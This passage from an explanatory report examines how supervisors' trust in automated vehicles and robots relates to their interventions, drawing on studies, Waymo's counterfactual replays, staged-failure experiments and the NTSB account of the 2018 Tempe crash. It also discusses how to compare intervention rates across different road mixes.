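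Operators who started with the poor vehicle drove the better ones by hand over longer distances than operators who started with the best vehicle. Freedy and colleagues treat manual distance as an objective measure of trust, but they do not report how closely it matched the ratings.

Some later studies collect no trust ratings. In *Quantifying Trust in Human-Robot Interaction for Advanced Air Mobility Systems*, Zanjanpour, Kokate and colleagues had 40 participants fly a simulated drone past obstacles 30 times. In automatic mode, the drone took the shortest path, with an unknown risk of collision. In manual mode, participants set their own waypoints. Over the 30 runs, their paths came closer to the shortest one, with a correlation of −0.23 between run number and relative path length. Zanjanpour and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, but practice at placing waypoints would have the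 same effect. They also excluded the runs in which participants relied on the drone most, those flown in automatic mode from start to finish.

### Railway signallers at work

Balfe and colleagues observed 21 British railway signallers at work, each with at least five years' experience of Automatic Route Setting (ARS), software that sets routes for trains according to the timetable. The signaller watches the screens and can set a route before the software does or stop the software from setting routes on part of the track. An observer sat with each signaller for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and recorded what he was doing every five seconds. The signaller then rated his agreement with 19 statements about the software, including "I trust ARS".

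Signallers spent an average of 9% of their time intervening, with a range of 1% to 19%. Because traffic differed between workstations, Balfe and colleagues compared each signaller only with others at the same workstation, and sorted them into low, medium and high intervention groups. They excluded repeat observations and two observations with significant disruption, which left 19 signallers. The eight in the low group reported more trust than the five in the high group. The gap was about 1.4 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistic, which is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.6.

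This is a large difference, but with 13 people the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 standard deviations. Leaving out the middle group also makes the correlation look stronger than it would be among all signallers. The two groups differed significantly on seven of the 19 statements, where chance would produce about one. None of the seven would pass the much stricter threshold that statisticians often use when they run 19 tests at once.

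The groups differed most consistently on the statements about understanding. Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions. The groups differed on only one of the six statements about reliability and competence, although competence had been the main basis of trust in the factory experiments. Balfe and colleagues suggest that competence matters less in an industry where the equipment has to be reliable and the staff are highly trained.

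Poor understanding of the software may lead signallers to intervene. The software does not show which route it will set next, so a signaller who cannot predict it has good reason to act first. But intervening could also limit understanding, because a signaller who keeps setting routes by hand seldom sees what the software would have done and so has fewer chances to learn how it works.

One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation, intervened far more on one day than on the other, although the workstation was reportedly running smoothly both times. The study does not explain the difference. A 90-minute sample may therefore not reliably show how often a person usually intervenes, let alone how much they trust the system.

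### Drivers' ratings and their decisions

Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) found in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* that drivers' ratings and decisions can depend on different things. They showed 42 university students videos of a Level 3 car in situations such as a broken-down truck at the roadside. Half the students first watched ten videos in which the car coped every time, to induce over-trust, while the other half watched ten in which it failed, to induce under-trust. All the students then watched 20 more videos, in which the car handled 95%, 80% or 70% of the situations safely. Each student completed all three versions, two days apart.

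Every video paused before the outcome, and the students said whether they would take over. After seeing what the car did, they said whether they wanted to change that decision, then rated their trust on six seven-point scales.

Ratings in the last 20 videos closely followed the car's accuracy, which accounted for 78% of the variation left after removing the other effects (partial eta squared). The first ten videos did not significantly affect average ratings. In the under-trust group, trust in the most accurate car rose from 1.8 to 3.9 after one more video.

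Takeover decisions showed the opposite pattern. Ayoub and colleagues measured how often a student's first decision matched the outcome, which meant leaving a successful car alone or taking over from one that was about to fail. Accuracy had no significant effect on this *agreement fraction*, but the first ten videos accounted for 18% of its variation, by the same measure of effect size. Students who had started with successes had higher agreement fractions, and those who had started with failures were more likely to change their minds after their first decision.

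Students made their decisions before the outcome of each video and rated their trust after it, and trust fell sharply whenever the car had just failed. A car that fails in six of 20 videos will therefore get lower average ratings than one that fails in one, even if nobody has formed a lasting opinion of either. This makes it less certain that people quickly learn what a car can do but go on acting on their first impressions.

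The agreement fraction is also an awkward measure of trust because it depends on how often students decide correctly. A student who never took over would score 95% with the best car and 70% with the worst, while a student who could predict every failure would score 100% with both. The fraction combines two of the four groups of situations described earlier, the caught failures and the situations rightly left alone. Ayoub and colleagues do not report whether a student with a lower rating was more likely to take over in the next video, which would have been a more direct test.

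A simulator study by Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019), *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, comes closer to linking trust with a specific intervention. In the study, 13 people drove with adaptive cruise control, which maintains a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead. They reported their trust continuously with two paddles on the steering wheel. Pressing neither paddle meant complete trust, pressing one meant moderate trust, and pressing both meant complete distrust.

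The system handled the first two scenarios safely. The third ended with a trailer swerving around a stopped vehicle, which the system was poor at detecting. Because of equipment problems, data were available for only ten drivers, five of whom crashed. Among the nine who braked before any collision, those who had reported more trust during the event tended to brake later. The correlation was 0.75, with a wide 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.94.

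The correlation is in the expected direction, and when drivers brake matters more than whether they wish to take over in a paused video. But a driver who was too surprised to press a paddle would be recorded as completely trusting, and drivers who noticed the danger early would both press the paddles and brake sooner, which could produce much of the correlation. Liu and colleagues also added up trust over the dangerous event without defining when the event ended. If the total ran until each driver braked, braking late would itself have increased it.

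Not every driver fit the pattern. One woman reported more trust than two of the drivers who crashed, but she braked hard enough to stop less than half a metre from the vehicle.

### What California's reaction times cannot show

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for signs of trust on real roads. They made two arguments using California's first disengagement reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. The reports contain no measurement of trust, so neither argument is based on one.

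Dixit and colleagues first argue that drivers' reaction times lengthened as their trust grew. California defined reaction time as the time between the car's alert about a technology failure and the driver's taking control. It averaged about 0.83 seconds at both Google and Mercedes-Benz and rose slightly as each company accumulated miles. The correlations between miles and reaction time are 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, so miles account for less than 3% of the variation at either company.

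Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret. The miles are a running total for the company, so a driver hired last week counts as having the same experience as one who has driven for a year. Later alerts may also have been less urgent or come on different roads. Selection is another problem, because a reaction time exists only if the driver had not taken over before the alert. As drivers learned to spot trouble early, the obvious cases could have dropped out of the data, and average reaction time would then rise as supervision improved, because people react more slowly to the surprises that remain.

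The second argument is that drivers lose trust after many automatic disengagements and start taking over more often themselves. Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the monthly rates of automatic and manual disengagements per mile, and 0.82 between the cumulative rates.

These figures combine data from Mercedes-Benz, which reported about 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and Google, which reported about 1.1. If one company has high rates of both kinds and the other has low rates of both, the combined data will show a strong correlation even if the two rates are unrelated within each company. The rates are also cumulative, so each month's figure includes all the earlier months and the points are not independent.

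The quality of the car is a simpler explanation than trust, because a car with poor software hands back control more often and also makes more errors that a driver has to correct. Google reported 69 manual takeovers and said it included only those that safe operation required. Its simulations indicated that 13 of them would otherwise have ended in a collision, and it classed the other 56 as safety-critical too. This fits better with drivers correcting real errors, which they would have to do however much they trusted the car, although Dixit and colleagues regard it as further evidence for the role of trust.

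*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) repeats the claim in its review of earlier studies, describing the correlated disengagements as an indication of the drivers' trust. It also notes that reaction times were available only in the reports for 2015 to 2017, so nobody can test the first argument on California's later data. A proper test would need each driver's identity, the kind of alert, the traffic at the time and a rating of trust.

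### Estimating trust while people work

Questionnaires interrupt supervisors, so engineers have built models that estimate trust from events as they happen. Xu and Dudek published an early one, OPTIMo, in 2015. It treats the supervisor's trust in a robot as a hidden quantity and updates the probability of each possible trust level after each new experience. Xu and Dudek trained a separate version for each person because people differ in how readily they step in.

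Suppose, for example, that a model gives a 70% chance that a supervisor's trust is high. Suppose also that supervisors with high trust interrupt the robot on 10% of difficult tasks, and those with low trust on 40%. If this supervisor interrupts on a difficult task, the chance that her trust is high falls to 37%. If she does not, it rises to 78%. The calculation works only if the interruption rates are right for her, and researchers need trust ratings to estimate those rates.

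Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, estimated such rates for a simulated robot arm on a mobile base that collected objects from shelves. Eleven students supervised the robot while keeping a cursor on a moving ball. In each of 60 trials, the robot either asked for help or tried to collect the object, and the student could interrupt an attempt and finish the job by remote control. The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every trial. The average was 7.4 after the robot succeeded, 6.6 after it failed and 6.2 after a student interrupted it. Because the students gave their ratings after the trials, these averages do not show whether low trust led to the interruption or followed from it.

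The fitted model gives the probability that a student leaves the robot alone. The table shows the interruptions it predicts for a student who scores about 85% on the tracking task.

| | Trust of 3 out of 10 | Trust of 8 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Object easy to reach | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Obstacle in the way | 21% | 9% |

When the object is easy to reach, almost nobody interrupts at any level of trust, so interruptions reveal almost nothing about trust. They are more informative when the object is difficult to reach, but the second task also strongly affects them. With trust at 7 and an obstacle in the way, the model predicts that a student who scores 85% on tracking will interrupt 11% of attempts, and one who scores 50% will interrupt 33%. Students in an earlier experiment without the tracking task interrupted almost twice as often overall. A model that left out the second task would therefore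 overestimate trust in supervisors who were busy with it.

Mangalindan and Srivastava then let the robot use estimates of trust to decide when to ask for help. They used a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses about a person's current trust and gives more weight to those that best explain what the person does. Five new participants interrupted this robot 16 times, compared with 23 times for a version that always tried to collect the object itself. The robot that asked for help made fewer attempts that participants could interrupt, which may explain part of the drop. The filter did not use trust ratings, and Mangalindan and Srivastava do not report checking its estimates against any. The better results, including a higher median score, therefore do not show that the estimates of trust were accurate.

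In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) predicted trust from the system's performance. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. They could intervene by spreading the robots out, which sped up the search, or by drawing them together, which made detection more reliable. Participants reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without a report.

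Trust rose and fell at similar speeds in about 59% of participants. Another 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the reverse. Models fitted to these three groups had smaller worst-case errors than one model for everyone. People can therefore differ in trust after watching the same performance, so a single conversion from intervention rate to trust is unlikely to be accurate for everyone.

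Williams and colleagues include an equation that links trust to the supervisor's next intervention, but they report no test of how well it works. It might not work well in this task, because a supervisor who widens the formation in response to low fuel is adjusting the search and may trust the robots completely.

### How far the results agree

In experiments that measured both trust and intervention, people who reported more trust generally intervened less or later. This held for factory operators, signallers, drivers with cruise control and supervisors of a robot arm. The agreement is more convincing because the tasks and measures were so different. There are exceptions, though. Operators with high self-confidence may take over from a machine they trust, and the operators in Freedy's study came to trust a poor vehicle as they learned to compensate for it.

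The studies agree much less about the size of the effect. The only two correlations available for real or simulated transport are about 0.6, from 13 signallers, and 0.75, from nine drivers. Both are probably too high, for the reasons given above. Even a true correlation of 0.6 would be of limited use for judging an individual, because knowing how often a person intervenes would narrow the range of plausible trust ratings by only about a fifth.

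None of these experiments compared interventions with trust ratings among test-fleet safety drivers. Those drivers follow training and instructions on when to take over, which should further weaken the link between their interventions and their trust.

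## Checking whether trust is too low or too high

An analyst who suspects that supervisors trust a system too little can start with the intervention log, which records every unneeded takeover. Over-trust is harder to check because the analyst has to look beyond the log for situations where supervisors took over too late or not at all.

### Were the takeovers needed?

To check for under-trust, the analyst first removes planned stops, courtesies and other takeovers that had nothing to do with how the car was driving. The analyst then estimates what the car would have done in each remaining case if the supervisor had not taken over. Finally, the analyst groups similar situations and works out how often the car would have failed in each group.

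Grouping is necessary because a single unneeded takeover may still have been the right decision. Suppose drivers in a large fleet took over 10,000 times behind parked vans, and the threshold for braking is a 0.1% chance of a collision, as in the earlier example. If the car would have hit something in 20 of those cases, the chance was about 0.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.12% to 0.31%, and the drivers were right to take over every time. If the car would have hit something only once, they probably trusted it too little around vans.

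The easiest way to find out what the car would have done is to ask the driver. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes users of a test version of Tesla's FSD, one of whom grabbed the wheel because the car "almost drove into a building". Drivers may well be right about such cases, but they know only what the car did before they took over. Another user took over to avoid an object in the road and was sure the car would have hit it, but hadn't seen the object until a passenger pointed it out. An analyst would count this as a needed intervention and credit the driver with catching the danger, although the passenger noticed it first.

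### Replaying a takeover

Developers can get a better answer from counterfactual simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo does it:

1. The simulator takes the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recordings from its sensors.
2. The driving software runs from that point as if nobody had touched the controls, which gives the path the car would have followed.
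3. Analysts compare this path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the car never occupies the same space as another road user, they record no contact.
4. If there is an overlap, a model of human behaviour replaces the other road user's recorded movements, and the analysts check again.
5. If the two still touch, the analysts estimate the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

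The fourth step is needed because other people reacted to what the car actually did. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, the car slows for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle behind it continues at full speed and hits it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

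Waymo's model supplies that missing reaction. In the model, people start to brake or swerve when events depart from what they expected, after a delay and within the limits of human braking and steering. Waymo fitted it to recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, with separate versions for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The model only has to predict a few seconds of behavior, which is much easier than predicting a minute of driving.

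The analyst also has to choose which version of the software to run. Waymo used the version that was in the car at the time of each takeover. The latest version would have given misleading results, because engineers had already used these takeovers to improve it.

### Waymo's 6.1 million miles

Schwall and colleagues applied this method to all of the roughly 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with an operator on board. They also included 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. They counted any contact, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

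| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |

In 27 of the 29 simulated cases, the operator had prevented any contact. In the other two, the car did touch something after the takeover, but Schwall and colleagues counted the simulated outcome because it was worse. The most severe event was a simulated collision with a vehicle that turned left across the car's path. Other road users had broken a rule or made an error in nearly every case.

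The 27 prevented contacts amount to one every 226,000 miles, with an exact interval of about 155,000 to 343,000 miles. Schwall and colleagues also report that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. The share that prevented a contact is far below the roughly one in five in Google's first report to California, partly because the Phoenix study includes every disengagement, while Google counted only those required for safety.

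We therefore cannot conclude that Waymo's operators distrusted the car 99.9% of the time. Schwall and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of disengagements were related to safety, but they do not give the number. Checking for under-trust requires knowing how often the car would have failed in the situations that worried its operators, and nobody outside Waymo can work that out without the number.

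### Where a replay can mislead

The model of other people's behaviour produces one response to each situation, but real people vary. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and some harmless replays might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been looking at a phone. In one simulated collision, a car was coming the wrong way down the road at night, and the Waymo car stopped in its lane. The analysts assumed that the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not react, so the replay ends with a 29-mile-an-hour impact. An alert driver might have avoided the collision.

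Simulating a single typical response represents small risks especially poorly. If each of 100 takeovers prevented a 1% chance of a collision, the drivers prevented one collision on average, but a replay in which everyone reacts normally could show none. Running each replay many times with different reaction times would give a probability of collision instead of a yes or no. Schwall and colleagues mentioned this option but chose the simpler method for transparency.

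Another weakness is that the developer evaluates its own system. Waymo wrote the driving software, the behaviour model and the method for grading severity, and the behaviour model is proprietary. This matters even if the engineers are honest, because reasonable people can disagree about how quickly a cyclist would have swerved. An outside auditor could test a simulator by replaying moments when nobody took over and checking how often the simulated outcome matches the recorded one.

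A third problem arises when drivers are told to take over early. If a driver brakes five seconds before a possible collision, the simulator has to predict much more than if she waits until the last second, so replays are least certain for the most cautious drivers. Comparing drivers who had the same training and instructions is fairer. A driver who takes over behind vans five times as often as her colleagues on the same route, but prevents no more collisions, is more likely to trust the system too little.

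### What did the supervisor miss?

Missed interventions that end in a collision are at least recorded. In Waymo's data, 19 actual contacts happened with an operator on board, and operators prevented another 27. If they could have prevented all 19, they prevented only 59% of the contacts they could have. But in most of the 19, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car, often while it was stopped, and the operator probably could not have prevented the contact. The true share is therefore likely to be much higher, though the paper does not assess whether a better supervisor could have prevented each contact.

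Most misses do not end in a collision, because another driver brakes or a cyclist happens to be a metre further on. Analysts look for misses in four main ways.

| Method | What it detects | What it overlooks | Cost and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss review | Real interventions that came late or not at all | Dangers that no sensor recorded | A lot of staff time; records the public |
| Staged failures | The share of known failures that supervisors catch | Behaviour outside the test | Needs many people; exposes them to some danger and usually relies on surprise |
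| Takeover time against time available | Late responses, and failures that nobody could have caught | Why the response was late | Cheap once there are events to time |
| Gaze monitoring | Supervisors who are not looking | Supervisors who look but do not realise they must act | Cheap cameras; constant surveillance of staff |

In a near-miss review, analysts search recordings of all the driving, not only the takeovers, for small gaps, run red lights and emergency braking by other road users. They then judge whether a supervisor should have stepped in. A later version of the car's software or a separate camera system will do better at this search than the version that was driving, which will miss whatever it missed on the road.

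Two independent searches also give an estimate of how many misses both overlooked. If one search finds 20 misses and another finds 15, with ten in common, the second found half of the misses that the first found. If it also found about half of all misses, its 15 imply a total of about 30. The two searches together found 25, so both overlooked about five. This is probably an underestimate, because dangers that are hard for one search to find tend to be hard for the other.

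### Staged failures

The surest way to know how many interventions were needed is to cause the failures deliberately. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses second by second how the 76 drivers in two of those experiments reacted.

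Each driver supervised a Volvo that steered and kept its distance behind another car for 30 minutes without a mistake. A safety driver in the back seat secretly stood in for part of the automation, a method called Wizard of Oz. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary inflatable car or a garbage bag. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told the drivers that they were responsible for supervising the system and that it might not react to objects in the lane. Sixty of the drivers had received classroom training on the system's limits.

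Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 39%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, in the groups required to hold the wheel, their hands on it. That requirement made no difference to the crash rate. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a follow-up in which 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act.

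Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, and they generally responded later than the others. This fits the smaller cruise-control experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which half the drivers crashed. In the Volvo study, though, the drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle without braking may explain it by saying they trusted the car. The drivers could also have been less careful because they were on a closed track with two staff behind them. A driver might think it safer to hit a garbage bag than to swerve, but the crash rate was similar for the inflatable car.

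A surprise of this kind works properly only once per person. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), each participant drove a simulated Level 3 car four times, and each time it began following the vehicle ahead too closely. Among the 50 people with usable data, the share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the session to 28% after. The study had no comparison group that saw no failures, so the simulator itself may explain part of the drop. Even so, someone whose opinion has changed that much will probably supervise the fourth drive differently from the first. An estimate of how often people miss a rare failure should therefore rely mainly on first encounters, which means recruiting a new person for nearly every data point.

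In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested how well people monitored an automated system for a single failure. Participants were more likely to miss the failure late in a session than near the start.

The ethics of staging a deliberate failure depend mostly on where it happens. In a simulator, the main risk is motion sickness. On a track, the organisers can use soft obstacles and give a second person a set of controls. Disabling a car's pedestrian detection on a public street to see whether the safety driver notices would endanger people who never agreed to take part. A company can instead insert a false object or a false fault message into the supervisor's display, but this tests only whether the supervisor watches it.

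Staged crashes can be made more realistic by basing them on real ones. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study with real vehicles, drew on crashes such as one in December 2022, when a Level 2 car on an urban expressway drove into an engineering vehicle in a construction zone. It was 11 p.m., but the lighting was good and nothing blocked the view. The car gave no warning or request to take over. The study attributes the crash partly to over-reliance.

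### Was there enough time?

A missed intervention is evidence of over-trust only if an attentive supervisor could have intervened in time. The analyst therefore has to compare the time the supervisor took with the time available, counting from when the danger became visible.

In the Volvo experiment, drivers could first see the object about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car ahead blocked their view from about eight seconds before impact until that car changed lanes, and the object was fully visible again only 2.5 seconds before impact. Most drivers avoided it, so the task was possible. But drivers who noticed the object at first sight and remembered it had about 11 seconds to respond, while everyone else had less than three.

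Other failures leave drivers no usable time. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people drove a simulated Level 2 car that reached its limits in a bend, and all of them crossed into oncoming traffic. Their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, partly because they had to put their hands back on the wheel. In a second scenario, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator, although half the group had received the kind of explanation found in a car's manual. When every driver fails, as in the bend, the result is better evidence about the system's design than about any one driver's trust.

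Knowing how the same people perform without automation helps the analyst judge whether they took over late. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when supervising a hands-off Level 2 car than when driving manually. Most were proactive when driving manually. However, supervising slows people somewhat even if their trust is well calibrated. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* explains that supervisors lose track of the traffic and of what the automation is doing, sometimes because their minds wander on a monotonous road, and that recovering this awareness may take longer than a sudden failure allows. Treating every late takeover as over-trust would wrongly blame supervisors for these delays.

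### Watching the supervisor

Cameras can reveal poor supervision before anything goes wrong. In a further analysis of the Volvo drivers, summarised by Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers were more likely to crash if they had looked at the road too little, stared too fixedly at its centre, or responded slowly to reminders during the uneventful half hour. Looking at the road too little was the most common pattern, seen in 70% of those who crashed. Gaze during the half hour was therefore informative, even though the drivers were looking straight at the obstacle at the critical moment.

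Posture may also help show how much a driver trusts the system. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, most drivers moved their feet well away from the pedals only when they reported complete trust in the cruise control. Two very cautious drivers did the opposite, so judging their trust from foot-camera footage would have given the wrong result.

The best-known study of supervision on ordinary roads is more reassuring. Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT (2019) examined nearly 19,000 disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and concluded that drivers remained vigilant enough to handle the difficult situations they encountered. The volunteers were few and knew that cameras were recording them. A bigger problem is that the analysis starts from disengagements, and a driver who failed to notice a problem did not disengage. The method is therefore good at showing that drivers who responded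 did so in time, but it is poor at finding cases where drivers failed to respond. Seegert and colleagues' 2026 road test in Germany and the 2026 study of takeovers in everyday driving have the same gap, because both start from takeovers that drivers made.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car and its operator were doing.

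| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Travels at about 44 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Keeps changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
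| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Still moving at 39 miles an hour | Turns the wheel |

The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, so the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency.

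Uber did track interventions. When an operator took over, a tablet showed two icons for ten seconds. "Critical" meant that the situation was potentially hazardous, and "Autonomy" meant that it was not, usually because the car had only behaved oddly. The operator's on-the-spot judgment was close to the distinction between needed and unneeded interventions, but neither icon covered interventions that the operator failed to make.

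The fatal trip shows how little such a system can reveal, because nothing in the operator's record of interventions would have worried a manager. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned that it was disengaging. The operator took control within three seconds, tagged the event and switched the automation back on ten seconds later, as her training required. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a reward for her performance at the end of 2017.

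The camera facing her showed that while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. On the previous loop, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

Uber already had this video equipment but rarely reviewed the recordings. Managers made occasional spot-checks, usually after someone reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so there is no way to tell what share of offenders it caught. In autumn 2017, it had also stopped putting a second operator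 in each car. This left nobody else in the car to notice problems and gave the remaining operator the job of tagging events.

Uber's crash history would not have revealed the problem either. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. One test car struck a bent bollard that was leaning into its lane, which may have been a missed intervention. Another operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which shows that taking over also carries risk.

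The NTSB asked whether a better supervisor could have prevented the death. Allowing for drivers not usually scanning beyond their own lane as they come round a bend, it concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. Moray and Inagaki wanted investigators to apply this kind of standard before calling anyone complacent, and the operator plainly fell short of it. What she believed is less certain. She may have been confident that the car would stop for anything, or she may have stopped thinking about it. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and named it as the probable cause, with Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

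Simulations after the crash show both good and bad practice. Volvo tested whether its own disabled braking system would have helped, using 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, then repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. Uber replayed the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018 and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Its engineers had written that version after studying the crash, so the result shows that they had fixed a known fault but is poor evidence of how the new software would handle a different one.

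When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The camera would have detected the operator in Tempe looking away on her first loop, but it would not help a driver like those in the Volvo experiment, who watched the obstacle and waited for the car to act.

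### Supervision as failures become rarer

Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, argues that a record like this makes supervision harder. A supervisor who sees a failure every few months has less reason to stay alert, and less practice at handling failures, than one who sees a failure every hour, and so is less likely to catch each remaining failure. A better car can therefore be as dangerous to test as a worse one, or more so.

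Harm on the road depends on the number of failures multiplied by the share that supervisors miss. The figures below are invented, and each covers a million miles.

| Failures needing an intervention | Share missed | Caught, and so in the log | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 98 | 2 |
| 10 | 20% | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Between the first row and the second, failures fall tenfold but the share that supervisors miss rises from 2% to 20%, so they still miss two. If they make no unneeded interventions, the mean distance between interventions rises from about 10,000 miles to 125,000, and the company's testing appears twelve times safer. In the third row, supervisors miss more than twice as many failures as in the second, yet the mean distance between interventions rises again.

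This effect is limited because supervisors can't miss more than 100% of failures. If they miss 2% at first, a more than fiftyfold fall in failures must reduce harm, even if they stop watching altogether. The danger Koopman describes is greatest when the car is reliable enough to make its supervisor inattentive but not yet reliable enough to drive unsupervised.

How fast the missed share rises in practice is uncertain, because no study described here has measured it for one test fleet's supervisors as the fleet's cars improved. The NTSB cites laboratory research in which people detected failures less reliably when failures were rare, and concludes that operators grow more complacent as automation improves. The Volvo experiment fits this, since 28% of drivers crashed after half an hour of faultless automation, but it had no less reliable car for comparison. Neither result shows that a tenfold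 fall in failures makes the missed share ten times larger. The attention of trained safety drivers who have a colleague beside them, short shifts and a camera on their eyes may well decline more slowly than that of a volunteer alone at the wheel.

A company could stage failures to measure how often supervisors miss them. In 50 first encounters with a staged failure, it would expect about one miss if supervisors overlook 2% of failures and about ten if they overlook 20%, so even a modest programme could distinguish the two rates. Frequent tests would make pedestrians safer by keeping supervisors alert, but they would spoil the measurement because supervisors would come to expect failures that are normally rare.

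## Reading a low rate when hard situations are rare

A fleet can have a low intervention rate because its cars seldom meet difficult situations. The two hypothetical systems below each drive 100,000 miles, but X drives ten times as many miles on hard roads as Y.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy miles | 90,000 | 99,000 |
| Interventions on easy roads | 9 | 11 |
| Miles per intervention on easy roads | 10,000 | 9,000 |
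| Hard miles | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Interventions on hard roads | 20 | 4 |
| Miles per intervention on hard roads | 500 | 250 |
| Miles per intervention overall | 3,448 | 6,667 |

Y needs help more often than X on both easy and hard roads, but it goes almost twice as far between interventions overall because 99% of its miles are easy. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Comparing the systems on the same roads

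To remove the effect of the mix, the analyst chooses one mix for both systems and averages each system's rates using those shares. With 95% easy miles, the results are:

- X: 0.95 × (1 ÷ 10,000) + 0.05 × (1 ÷ 500) = 0.000195 interventions per mile, or one every 5,128 miles
- Y: 0.95 × (1 ÷ 9,000) + 0.05 × (1 ÷ 250) = 0.000306 interventions per mile, or one every 3,273 miles

The analyst has to average the rates, not the distances. Averaging X's 10,000 and 500 miles with the same weights would give 9,525 miles, almost twice the right answer. Distances also make improvements hard to compare, as Waymo explains on its safety record web page. An increase from 750,000 to 1 million miles between crashes means 25% fewer crashes, while an equal increase from 250,000 to 500,000 means 50% fewer.

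When both systems drive the same mix of roads, Y needs more interventions per mile than X because it is worse on both kinds of road. In other cases, the ranking depends on the mix. If Y went 20,000 miles between interventions on easy roads, it would need fewer interventions per mile than X when more than about 97.6% of the miles were easy, and more when the share was lower.

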